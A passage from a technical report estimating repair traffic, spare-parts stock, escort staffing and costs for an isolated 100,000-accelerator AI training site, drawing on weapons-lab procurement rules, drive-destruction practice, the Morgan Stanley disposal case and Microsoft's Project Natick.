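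The draft combines sampling with rules on signed firmware and attestation that apply to every accelerator in a Weight Enclave. A site could do the same for all its spares, with quick checks on every part and slower ones on a sample. The quick checks could include comparing each serial number with a list the vendor sent separately, checking the packaging seals and reading the firmware. X-rays and electrical tests could cover every accelerator and a random sample of simpler parts. Suppliers should not know in advance which parts the site will select.

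Buying spares in bulk would make inspection easier. A stock of 500 compute trays, about what Lenovo's 2% guideline implies for 100,000 GPUs, could arrive with the original order and be inspected before the first failure. Technicians could then install trays that had already passed, while replacements from the vendor went to the back of the stock, giving the site weeks to inspect each one. An attacker would also find it harder to predict where or when a particular tray would enter service.

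Returned parts need the same treatment as new ones. This includes a site's own GPU that comes back with "no fault found", because people outside the site have had it for weeks. NIST's inspection guidance applies specifically to components that have left the organization's control, and lists changed packaging or a different supplier as reasons to look more closely.

### Who should do the repairs

A site has three main ways to staff repairs that need expert knowledge. It can escort visiting engineers, vet a group of vendor engineers as if they were its own staff, or train its own technicians.

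Escorting is the easiest option to start with, since the vendor keeps its usual staff and the site controls each visit. Its weakness is that an escort can watch an engineer without understanding the work. An engineer who handles hundreds of small parts could swap one in seconds, and an escort on the fourth visit of the day will probably be less attentive. NIST's requirement for a technically qualified escort helps, but such an escort could often do the repair. The site could therefore have the escort handle the tools while the visitor gives instructions. This would be slower, but the visitor would never need to touch the machine.

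Vetting vendor engineers would suit a site with enough work for a permanent team. A small group that comes every day learns the building and its rules, and the site can train and monitor them as it does employees. The draft already assigns sensitivity levels to outside developers, so extending these to repair engineers would be a modest change. Thiergart and colleagues base their vetting on a private version of the US government's background form. They add interviews for the two highest levels and a new check every 13 months for the highest.

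They also acknowledge that a private company cannot investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and may need government help to resist the most capable nation-states. Privacy laws in US states such as California and Illinois could also limit monitoring. Vendor engineers answer to another employer, which may move them to a different customer, so a contract could require a fixed team and advance notice of changes. Vetting reduces the risk but does not remove it, so a vetted engineer should still work under the two-person rule.

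Training the operator's own technicians would reduce the number of outsiders the most. A cluster with 100,000 accelerators has so many faults that escorting vendor engineers is expensive, and its own technicians would get enough regular practice at the common repairs to make training worthwhile. Rare faults would still need outside help, but the site could often set the broken part aside until a scheduled visit. The usual objection, which is a serious concern for a small site, is that one site's staff may forget how to do a repair they see once a year, while vendor engineers see faults from many customers.

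Employees can also be spies, and a trained technician on staff has more opportunity to tamper with hardware than a visitor who comes for an afternoon. The two-person rule, with rotating partners, and random inspections of finished repairs would help. The site could also bar whoever removes a part from approving its release. These measures would be necessary with visiting engineers too, since their escorts are employees.

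A very large site would probably do best to use its own technicians for routine work and a few vetted vendor engineers for difficult faults. Escorted visits would then be rare enough for staff to plan each one properly. Whether a site can do this depends partly on its supplier. Lenovo's terms already allow this arrangement, but a buyer of NVIDIA's own servers would have to negotiate for permission to replace GPUs and for the necessary training and tools.

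## How classified sites, cloud operators and sealed data centers handle repairs

The laboratories that design US nuclear weapons already run some of the world's largest computers in rooms that outsiders cannot freely enter. Their purchasing documents explain a good deal about repairs because bidders need to know the rules. Amazon and Microsoft also run isolated cloud regions for secret government work, but they have less reason to publish how they handle repairs there.

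### El Capitan's unclassified first year

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, comes closest in size to a large AI cluster. It has more than 11,000 servers, according to TechFinitive's *HPE delivers ‘world’s fastest’ El Capitan supercomputer to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*. Each server holds four AMD accelerators with HBM, so the machine has about 44,000 of them, a little under half of 100,000.

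The laboratory first used El Capitan for unclassified work. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that HPE's staff installed the servers in spring 2024. Administrators gained access in June, and the first users then ran jobs on an unclassified network. The laboratory accepted the machine in October and moved it to the classified network in March 2025, about ten months after the last delivery.

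This order of events suits new machines because they tend to fail more often early on, as Delta did. A training site could likewise run its new cluster on public data at first, while the vendor's engineers are present and failed parts can go back under the ordinary warranty. It would load valuable weights only after the early failures had declined.

An AI company's accelerators lose value quickly, so a commercial site would probably allow only weeks rather than ten months. It would also have to inspect the hardware before sealing the site, since engineers with easy access during testing could plant something in it. LeGendre and Bertsch's account ends soon after the move, so it gives no evidence about repairs on the classified network.

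### What Los Alamos asks of its next supplier

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) sets requirements for bidders on the laboratory's next large classified machine. The requirements cover most of the repair process, but they don't show how repairs are done in practice.

The machine will stand in an area that requires a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's clearance for its most sensitive nuclear information. Uncleared US citizens may help install it, but the supplier has to arrange and pay for their escorts. Support staff who stay on site for the years of repairs that follow need their own clearances.

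Bidders must price two kinds of support for Los Alamos, which can choose either or neither. Under the first, the supplier covers hardware day and night and sends somebody to the site within four hours of a request. Under the second, the supplier works nine hours a day on weekdays and trains the laboratory's own staff to make repairs at other times. Even a weapons laboratory, then, sees training its own technicians as a normal option.

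The supplier has to keep enough parts on site for two weeks of normal repairs without a delivery. It sizes this stock from its own estimates of how often each part fails. If the parts run out early, the supplier pays to enlarge the stock, so it has little to gain from underestimating failure rates.

Los Alamos also wants complete spare servers equal to at least 1% of the machine. For a cluster of 12,500 servers, 1% is 125 spares, fewer than the 200 to 560 servers that a one-week repair turnaround might keep out of use. A 1% reserve can work only if most repairs finish quickly with parts already in the building.

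The spare servers run in a separate small cluster with its own network and storage, where staff can test new parts and diagnose failed ones. The supplier should not put a suspect part back into the main machine to see whether the fault returns. This rule is somewhat inconvenient, but it prevents one suspect part from causing repeated interruptions and visits to the racks.

The laboratory can also demand replacements before parts fail if a pattern of failures suggests that more are coming. The operator of an isolated AI site would want the same right.

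#### A smaller and quieter machine

Los Alamos limits the whole system, including storage, to 20 megawatts. If each accelerator and its share of the other equipment used 1.5 kilowatts, 20 megawatts would power about 13,000 accelerators, roughly an eighth of a 100,000-accelerator cluster.

Los Alamos also expects far fewer interruptions than Meta had. It asks that a job using the entire machine run for more than 24 hours on average before an interruption, while Meta's rates, scaled down to 13,000 accelerators, would mean about 4 to 10 interruptions a day. This is partly because Los Alamos counts repeat failures within eight hours as one. The target may also prove too ambitious. Either way, a support team planned around one interruption a day has not shown that it could handle dozens.

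### Which failed parts the weapons laboratories return

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia buy their more ordinary clusters together. In *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory answered bidders' questions about one such purchase, including what happens to broken hardware.

By default, failed parts go back to the supplier unless they contain non-volatile media. Livermore defines such media broadly, including drives and potentially motherboards, network cards, storage controllers and baseboard management controllers, because any of them might store passwords or details of the system's configuration. The laboratories need a statement of volatility for each of these parts before returning it. Ordinary memory modules are "not an issue".

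A part with non-volatile memory can still leave the site if the supplier provides a way to clear it and the laboratories' security staff approve the method. Livermore says it prefers to return as many parts as its procedures allow and has done so successfully. Each laboratory controls its own security plan, but all three try to agree with the supplier on one set of statements for these purchases.

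This is more permissive than the NSA's approach, under which staff would destroy much of the same hardware. It suggests that a secure site can return motherboards and network cards without unusual risk if it decides in advance how to erase each model. With thousands of identical servers, one review could cover every later failure of the same part.

The answers do not settle what to do with accelerators. In 2020 the laboratories had no firm plan to buy GPUs under this contract. By the same reasoning, only an accelerator's permanent memory would need clearing, but the laboratories might be more cautious about a chip that has held an entire weapons code, or a model, than about a memory module.

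The two purchases differ in several other ways:

| | Joint purchase led by Livermore, 2020 | Los Alamos, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Units of about 162 servers, up to 24 units in a cluster | One machine of up to 20 megawatts |
| Badge for repair staff | Ordinary uncleared badge | Q clearance |
| Parts kept on site | At least one week's supply | Two weeks' supply |
| Spare cluster for testing | Optional | Required, with 1% spare servers |

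The largest cluster in the joint purchase would have 3,888 servers, just under a third of the 12,500 in a 100,000-accelerator cluster. Livermore did not expect its repair staff to need clearances. Some of these clusters may be in less restricted areas, or laboratory employees may carry failed parts out to the supplier. Having employees carry parts out would suit an isolated training site well, because the supplier's engineer would never see the machine room.

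#### What happens to a whole machine at the end

When a machine is retired, the site has to decide what to do with every part at once. Los Alamos wants the supplier of its new machine to offer a removal service, with all storage media either destroyed to the laboratory's satisfaction or returned to it.

Retired government supercomputers usually go to "a big chipper", Andree Jacobson of the New Mexico Consortium told Route Fifty (2015). Jacobson's program saved some for university research, but it could never accept hard drives, flash memory or anything else that had stored data. Processors and ordinary memory could therefore leave government control intact.

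Old machines can also supply spares. OLCF's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes what happened when Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee retired Titan, an unclassified supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs. The recyclers found that the GPUs' custom packaging made them hard to sell, and sent some to a supercomputer of a similar design as spares. An isolated site with two generations of hardware could reuse parts from its own retired cluster. Those parts would have been under its control since they entered service, so they would need less inspection than refurbished parts from a vendor.

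### Tracking and destroying drives

Oak Ridge has also shown how quickly a site can destroy drives. OLCF's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) reports that the laboratory's own staff took nine months to process about 20,000 drives in 2019. When it later retired more drives, Oak Ridge brought in an outside company and processed about twice as many in under two months, at a lower cost.

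Those figures come to about 70 drives a day for the staff alone and more than 650 with the outside company. Even the staff alone could easily keep up with the failed drives from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The laboratory used the experience to argue for buying its own shredder. An isolated site should probably buy one from the start so that it needs no outside crew, but it would have to check that the machine cuts flash chips finely enough.

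Large cloud companies handle far more drives than Oak Ridge, and they describe their methods in general terms. Google says it tracks drives by barcode, overwrites them and verifies the result, and crushes and shreds any it cannot erase. Amazon says it keeps drives that have held customer data under its control until it has sanitized them by methods in NIST's guideline. These are the companies' own accounts, and they concern storage media. A training site would have to extend the same tracking to network cards and motherboards, as Livermore's definition of non-volatile media implies.

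### How Morgan Stanley lost track of its drives

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022) documents what can happen when an owner relies on a contractor to erase equipment after it has left the site. Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business closed two data centers in 2016 and hired a moving company to remove about 4,900 devices. Many held no data, but they included 53 storage arrays with about 1,000 hard drives. A cluster that removed 13 parts a day would remove a similar number each year.

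The moving company had no experience of destroying data. Under the plan, a specialist firm would wipe the devices, record each one in a database and issue certificates for those it destroyed. Morgan Stanley could look at the database at any time.

Early in the project, the moving company stopped using the specialist and began selling devices to another firm, without telling Morgan Stanley. The buyer could have wiped the drives, but nobody asked it to, and it understood that somebody already had, and it resold them. The moving company kept charging Morgan Stanley for wiping.

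The erasure step failed, and Morgan Stanley did not carry out three checks that should have caught the failure. It had not vetted either subcontractor, did not monitor the database, where new entries had stopped, and did not read the new buyer's paperwork. The moving company had forwarded that paperwork as certificates of destruction, but it showed only that the buyer had taken possession of the drives. In May 2017, Morgan Stanley lowered its risk rating for the moving company from "Moderate" to "Low".

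Morgan Stanley found out that October, when a consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say that drives from an online auction still contained the bank's data. Most of the drives are still missing. The bank recovered 14 in 2021, and 13 of them together contained at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information.

That happened even though the storage arrays split data across many drives. A stolen slice of a checkpoint should do less harm than a fragment of a customer file, which can be useful alone, because a thousandth of a model probably isn't. But someone who bought a whole batch of drives from one cluster might be able to put the slices back together.

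#### Missing devices and mismatched numbers

The SEC also describes smaller failures that a careful AI site could repeat. In 2017, the moving company provided a certificate for 61 servers containing 244 drives, but the drives' serial numbers did not match the bank's list because each drive carried more than one serial number and the two companies had recorded different ones. The drives no longer existed, so the bank had to ask the manufacturers which numbers belonged together.

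Accelerator trays could cause the same confusion on a larger scale, because the tray, its boards and its drives may all have their own serial numbers. Los Alamos reduces the problem by requiring every server to have a serial number that staff can either read without taking the server apart or look up from the management console. A training site should also decide which serial number to use before the first repair.

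Morgan Stanley separately lost 42 devices from its branch offices. The devices could encrypt their data, but the bank did not turn encryption on until 2018, and because of a flaw, the software then encrypted only newly written data. Cryptographic erase, which works by destroying the encryption key, would have left the older files readable.

Morgan Stanley paid a $35 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings and notified about 15 million customers, according to the SEC's *Morgan Stanley Smith Barney to Pay $35 Million for Extensive Failures* (2022). A banking regulator had already fined it $60 million over the same two data centers, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley fined $60 million over failed hardware oversight* (2020).

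A site avoids most of these problems if it erases or destroys every data-bearing part before the part reaches the loading dock. Its contractors can still lose a part after that, but the part should no longer hold any data.

### Microsoft's sealed data center

Microsoft tested running a data center without repairs. In spring 2018, its Project Natick team lowered a steel tube of servers to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left it there for two years. Nobody could reach the hardware, so when a server failed, the team took it offline. In a commercial version, Microsoft expected to replace all the servers together about every five years.

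Microsoft says its Project Natick underwater data center had 864 servers. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that 855 ran unattended for 25 months and eight days, while 135 others ran in an ordinary data center for comparison. Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land.

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that six of the 855 underwater servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of the 135 on land (5.9%). TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* gives eight underwater failures, but six fits Microsoft's ratio better. With only 14 failures in total, chance alone could put the true advantage anywhere from about 2.6 times to nearly 30 times. The underwater servers almost certainly did better,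 but "eight times" is a rough estimate.

Microsoft's team suspected two main causes. It had filled the tube with dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and nobody was inside to bump the equipment. The experiment changed both at once, along with the temperature conditions, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. If people cause a large share of failures, every repair visit slightly raises the chance of another repair, which gives secure sites an extra reason to limit visits.

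#### Why accelerators may do worse

CRN's *Microsoft’s Underwater Data Center A Success; Azure Ahead* lists 12 racks of Natick servers with field-programmable gate arrays, a type of accelerator whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. These are very different from modern training GPUs, which run hotter and have large stacks of HBM. Natick also had only 855 servers, about 7% as many as a 12,500-server cluster.

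GPU servers fail much more often than the servers in Natick's control group on land, where eight failures amounted to less than 3% of servers a year. At the rate of 2–5% a month that Li and colleagues cited, 40–72% of GPU servers would have at least one hardware failure in 25 months. If sealing them cut that rate to one-eighth, the share would fall to 6–15%. A remote reset would fix some of those faults. However, nobody has shown that nitrogen and an empty room would help GPUs as much as they seemed to help Natick's servers.

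An ordinary cloud service can move its programs off a failed server and continue with slightly less capacity. This is much harder for a training job, so a training cluster would need its spare servers installed and connected before it was sealed.

Microsoft has ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who heads the company's data-center operations, told DCD that the idea had worked but that Microsoft was not building underwater data centers anywhere. The company planned to apply the lessons elsewhere.

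### Robots in place of technicians

A robot that swaps parts could keep people out of the machine room without leaving failed servers in place for years. Drives and power supplies would be the natural parts to start with, because they slide out from the front of many servers. A liquid-cooled GB300 compute tray would be much harder to swap.

A robot would reduce the number of people near running machines at an isolated site and provide a precise log of every movement, but the same number of parts would cross the boundary. The robot would also bring in its own firmware, spare parts and service engineers, all of which would need the same checks as the servers'. It would probably need cameras to navigate, and Thiergart and colleagues' draft prohibits cameras in Red Zones. A site that wanted robots there would have to make an exception and ensure that the recordings never left.

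## A worked estimate for an isolated site with 100,000 accelerators

No operator has published a repair log from an isolated AI cluster, so any figure for one is an estimate. A simple model can still show roughly how many parts and people would cross the boundary. Let I be the number of interruptions a day, s the share of them that end with a part leaving the cluster, and q the daily number of removals for faults that stop no job. Daily removals R are then

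R = I × s + q

### Removals per day

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions a day (I) | 29 | 47 | 80 | Two Meta records and a Meta projection |
| Share needing a part (s) | 10% | 25% | 68% | Assumption, guided by field studies |
| Other removals a day (q) | 3 | 8 | 16 | Assumption |
| Removals a day (R) | 6 | 20 | 70 | Calculated |

The low and high shares come from how often operators took servers out of use, which they did for about 10% of errors in He and colleagues' data and at most 68% of failures in ByteDance's. Many of those servers returned to use without a new part, so 68% is an upper limit on the share of failures that needed one. The middle value is a judgment, close to the 27% of errors that a restart would not fix in the smaller of the two studies that Kim and colleagues cite, though a reset would clear some of those errors.

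The figures for q have the least evidence behind them. They assume that each of the 12,500 servers has 24 parts whose failure normally doesn't stop a job, such as redundant power supplies, fans and storage drives. Annual failure rates of 0.4%, 1% and 2% across these 300,000 parts give about 3, 8 and 16 removals a day.

The 2–5% monthly failure rate that Li and colleagues cited comes from *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), which reports that 2% of servers crashed in an average month and 5% in the worst case. A main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, and the vendor usually had to fix or replace the system. At these rates, 12,500 servers would have the 8 to 21 cases a day estimated earlier.

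The part of the model comparable to IBM's count is I × s, which gives 3, 12 and 54 removals a day in the low, middle and high cases. The middle case falls within IBM's range, while the high case is more than twice IBM's worst figure. IBM's count leaves out GPUs that fail without crashing their server, so the true number of removals could be somewhat higher. The low and high cases are unlikely because each needs all three inputs to be extreme.

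#### Repeat visits and wrong parts

The model assumes one visit and one part for each repair, but some repairs need more. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google repairs AI servers that each have more than 100 field-replaceable units. For a suspected processor fault, technicians first reseat the processor, then swap it, and finally swap the motherboard. The server goes through hours of tests after each attempt, and the wait for a technician is even longer.

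Google trained a model to identify the faulty part from test results and the server's wiring. In a live comparison with Google's existing rules, the model cut average repair time by 16.1% on one type of TPU server and 18.3% on H100 servers. The H100 result is less certain because it comes from only 225 repairs. If the savings came entirely from fewer visits, 20 visits a day would fall to about 17.

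Better diagnosis can also keep healthy accelerators inside the site. When several GPUs disappeared from a server at once, Google's model recommended repairing the PCIe connection in 76.3% of cases and the GPUs themselves in 8.5%. If the model was right, a technician who replaced the missing GPUs would usually have removed healthy ones.

### Escorts and technicians

Suppose each removal brings in an outside engineer for two hours, with two escorts, which is the stricter reading of Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard. The work is

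escort hours = visits × hours per visit × escorts

The middle case requires 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 person-hours of escorting a day, or ten people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. If each employee works 225 days a year, the site needs about 16 escorts on its payroll.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a day | 6 | 20 | 70 |
| Escort hours a day | 24 | 80 | 280 |
| Escorts on duty each day | 3 | 10 | 35 |
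| Escorts on the payroll | 5 | 16 | 57 |

Two trained employees could do each two-hour repair themselves, without a visiting technician. This would take 80 staff hours a day, the same as escorting visitors, but training takes time and the vendor has to agree.

If failures are independent, a site that averages 20 removals a day will have more than 30 on about five days a year. A liquid-cooled tray is likely to take longer than two hours.

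### Spare parts and batch faults

A site needs enough spares to last until the next delivery, plus a margin for bad luck. If D is the average demand over the resupply time and failures are independent, the stock that covers demand 99% of the time is about

S = D + 2.33√D

At 20 removals a day and 30 days between deliveries, D is 600 and the margin is 57, so the site needs 657 spares. The low case needs 211 spares and the high case needs 2,207.

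The total of 657 spares is enough only if any spare can replace any failed part. If the 600 removals are spread evenly over ten kinds of part, each kind needs 60 spares plus a margin of 18, which makes 780 spares across all ten kinds. Even then, there is about a 10% chance that at least one kind runs out.

Lenovo's guideline of about 500 spare compute trays for 100,000 GPUs looks adequate. If all 12 job-stopping removals a day in the middle case were trays, the site would need 404 spares for 30 days, and 500 would last a little over five weeks.

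#### What a shared defect does to the margin

The formula fails when many parts break for the same reason, as happened with Meta's drive firmware bug. According to Salpekar and colleagues, PCIe faults were negligible in Meta's earlier training, but the bug helped make them a significant problem in the 32,000-GPU job.

PCIe and drive faults together caused 6.5 interruptions a day when scaled to 100,000 GPUs, compared with 0.3 drive faults a day in the Llama 3 run. If every extra interruption had required a new drive, the site would have needed about 186 more drives in 30 days, over three times the margin of 57. This is an upper estimate because GPUs caused some of the PCIe faults and a firmware update might have fixed some of the drives.

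A bug that locked drives across the cluster at once would be much worse. Suppose the cluster has 100,000 drives and 1% of them lock in the same week. The site would need 1,000 replacements of one kind, more than its entire stock of spares. It would also have to destroy the 1,000 locked drives, which would take about two weeks at the 70 a day that Oak Ridge's own staff managed.

Accelerators can have shared defects too. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of the Titan supercomputer in which GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. It converts this to roughly 0.3 failures per GPU per year, which would mean 82 failed GPUs a day in a cluster of 100,000. Some of Titan's GPUs failed much earlier than expected and their replacements lasted longer, so this rate suits a stress test better than a normal estimate.

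Buying more spares is an expensive way to guard against such faults, and the extra stock may have the same defect. A site could instead buy drives from two manufacturers and install new firmware on a few servers first. Accelerators may have only one possible supplier, so the site would need a contract that guarantees replacements if a batch proves defective.

### The price of an accelerator that stays inside

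NVIDIA publishes no list price for its rack systems. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) reports analysts' estimates of about $4 million for a Blackwell Ultra rack and $6–9 million for a rack of the newer Rubin generation. A Blackwell Ultra rack has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, so the $4 million estimate works out to about $56,000 per GPU or $222,000 per tray. These figures are high for the GPUs and trays alone, because the rack price also covers switches, power equipment and cooling.

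Prices are likely to rise. Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the increase will apply from early 2027, which would bring the cost to about $64,000 per GPU. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (2026) gives the same total as MPAK for that later rack.

An idle accelerator is expensive as well. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of a B300, the GPU in a Blackwell Ultra rack, at $10.85 an hour on November 28, 2026. Seven months of rent at that price equals the $56,000 purchase cost. Rent includes electricity, staff and profit, so it overstates what an owner loses when a GPU sits idle, but it gives a common measure for comparing policies.

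### Four policies for failed parts

The comparison below uses the middle case of 20 removals a day, 12 of them after an interruption. It makes several further assumptions:

- Six of the 12 are accelerators. GPU problems caused 31% of interruptions in Meta's later job and 64% in the Llama 3 run.
- Each of the 12 idles a server with eight GPUs until its repair. The other eight removals idle nothing.
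- Vendor repairs take 5.5 days, the average for simple tickets in Kulkarni and colleagues' data. A workshop on site takes two days.
- The site pays full price to replace any accelerator that it keeps and cannot repair. A media-retention contract could reduce this cost.
- The workshop can repair half of the failed accelerators. No published data supports this figure.

| Policy | Intact parts leaving | Outside visits | Accelerators bought per year | Average idle GPUs (rental value per year) |
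|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal returns | 20 a day | 20 a day | None under warranty | 528 ($50 million) |
| Keep and destroy | None | 20 a day | $122 million | 528 ($50 million) |
| Workshop inside the boundary | None | 1–3 a day | $61 million | 192 ($18 million) |
| Leave in place, remove monthly | 600 a month | One team a month | None under warranty | 1,440 ($137 million) |

**Normal returns** are the cheapest policy but involve the most traffic, with about 7,300 parts going out and 7,300 replacements coming in each year. Somebody could make a mistake with any of them, such as shipping a drive without erasing it.

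**Keeping and destroying** failed parts prevents them from leaving the site, but visitors and new hardware would still come in. The site would keep 2,190 accelerators a year, or six a day, which is more than the average of 4.6 a day that Dell's 5% limit would allow. Other parts would add about $10 million a year if they cost $2,000 each.

A workshop reduces outside visits because the site's own technicians do most of the repair work. The estimate of one to three outside visits a day comes from Wen and colleagues, whose software could not diagnose about 6% of H100 cases and 17% of TPU cases and left those to experts. The site's own experts might handle some of them.

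An isolated site would struggle to build such software from its own records. Google had 81,015 H100 repair histories to learn from, and a site with 20 repairs a day would need 11 years to collect as many. The site could instead import a trained model, since Google's adapted to a newer GPU with a tenth of the data that a model trained from scratch needed.

Even if the workshop could not repair any accelerators, new accelerators and idle time would cost about $140 million a year, compared with $172 million for keeping and destroying failed hardware. The saving of about $32 million would then come entirely from faster repairs, which reduce idle time. The estimate leaves out the cost of the workshop's equipment and specialist staff. The vendor would also have to supply tools and documentation that it does not normally share.

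**Leaving parts in place** means the site switches off each failed server, and once a month a supervised team removes all the failed parts. Few people would be in the machine room for most of the month. But each batch of 600 parts would take 2,400 person-hours, or 60 people working for five days, at the earlier rate of two people for two hours per part. Inspectors would also have to check 600 outgoing and 600 incoming parts at once, unless the site spread that work over the following weeks.

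#### How long failed servers can stay in place

The idea of never repairing individual machines is old. *Architecture for Modular Data Centers* proposes shipping containers full of servers that nobody repairs, and calculates that a container of 1,000 systems still has 95% of its capacity after 50 failures. At the middle rate of 12 removals a day across 12,500 servers, a group of 1,000 GPU servers would reach 50 failures in about 52 days.

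A two-year seal like the one on Microsoft's underwater data center would therefore be far too long, because about half the servers would be out of use by the end unless sealing made them more reliable. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) likewise predicts that failures in sealed capsules would accumulate, so their performance would fall further and further behind that of similar clusters on land.

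Three months is more realistic. The site would need about 1,160 spare servers, or 9% of the cluster, already installed and connected. IBM kept a buffer of about 10% of its servers, so an operator has accepted a share this large before, but it would be expensive on a cluster of this size.

Hardware that tolerates more faults would make the intervals longer. *Oobleck* (2025) models data centers of 10,000 chips and compares ordinary chips, which need replacing after one fault, with a design that fails only after three. At fault rates where more than 50 ordinary chips would need replacing, an average of fewer than one tolerant chip would. This result comes from a simulation of a proposed design, although NVIDIA already applies a similar principle to part of the chip by including spare memory rows.

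Software can also help, particularly with finished models, which tolerate lost hardware better than training jobs do. Li and colleagues designed their recovery system for chips that may never rejoin the cluster. In one test, a model that lost 1/32 of its experts, the specialized sections that each handle part of the work, remained nearly as accurate.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows how much each affects the number of removals:

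| Input | Range | Removals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions needing a part | 10–68% | 13–40 |
| Interruptions a day | 29–80 | 15–28 |
| Removals for faults that stop no job | 3–16 | 15–28 |

The share of interruptions that need a replacement part matters most, and an operator can measure it easily. At 47 interruptions a day, one week of repair records would be enough to estimate a share of 25% to within about 5 percentage points. The operator could collect those records during an initial run on public data, once early failures had declined.

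Interruption rates are better known. *Aurora* (2025), which describes a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, reports failure rates in line with those of recent AI training clusters. Removals for faults that stop no job affect the total just as much, but almost nobody publishes figures for them.

The size of the replaceable unit affects cost more than any of these inputs. If the site has to keep a whole four-GPU tray for each failed accelerator, its yearly bill rises from $122 million to $487 million. Raising only the share that need a part, from 25% to 68%, would bring the bill to $324 million. Labor costs much less, about $3 million a year for 80 person-hours a day at an assumed $100 an hour.

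Other results depend mainly on the operator's decisions. Demand for spares doubles if the time between deliveries doubles, and the number of escorts falls sharply if employees do the repairs. The operator therefore has considerable control over traffic across the boundary, even if its hardware is no more reliable than Meta's.

### Running fewer chips or repairing them more slowly

A smaller cluster would need fewer removals per day, but the total for training the same model would be about the same. With 50,000 accelerators, the middle case falls from 20 removals a day to 10, and the site needs half as many escorts. But training would take about twice as long. A 90-day run on 100,000 accelerators and a 180-day run on 50,000 would each involve 1,800 removals.

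The smaller cluster would do slightly better than that because it would lose less time to interruptions, and its staff would have fewer repairs to supervise at once. But the number of parts that cross the boundary for each trained model would hardly change, and a company racing competitors may be unwilling to wait another three months.

Accepting slower repairs is more practical. In the middle case, each extra day of repair time idles another 12 servers, about 0.1% of the cluster, with a rental value of $9 million a year. The loss reaches 1% only when repairs take more than ten days. This supports Epoch AI's view that a delay of several days has little effect on training.

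*AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) supports this with a simulation of a job on 4,096 servers, in which the time for a manual repair was varied from one to three days. Repair time had no significant effect on training time, but the time to restart the job and the wait for a spare server did. The paper concludes that 32 extra servers would be enough, although the pool size it gives implies 64. Scaled in proportion to a job on 12,500 servers, that would be roughly 100 to 200 extra servers.

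The simulation's settings are hypothetical. Its basic failure rate is more than twice that of the Llama 3 run, so it probably does not underestimate the number of failures, but it does not cover repairs that take weeks. In the worked estimate, a 30-day repair time would put an average of 360 servers, or 2.9% of the cluster, out of use. Their rental value would be about $274 million a year.

A delay of about a week is therefore manageable if enough spare servers are ready, but the same number of parts would still fail.
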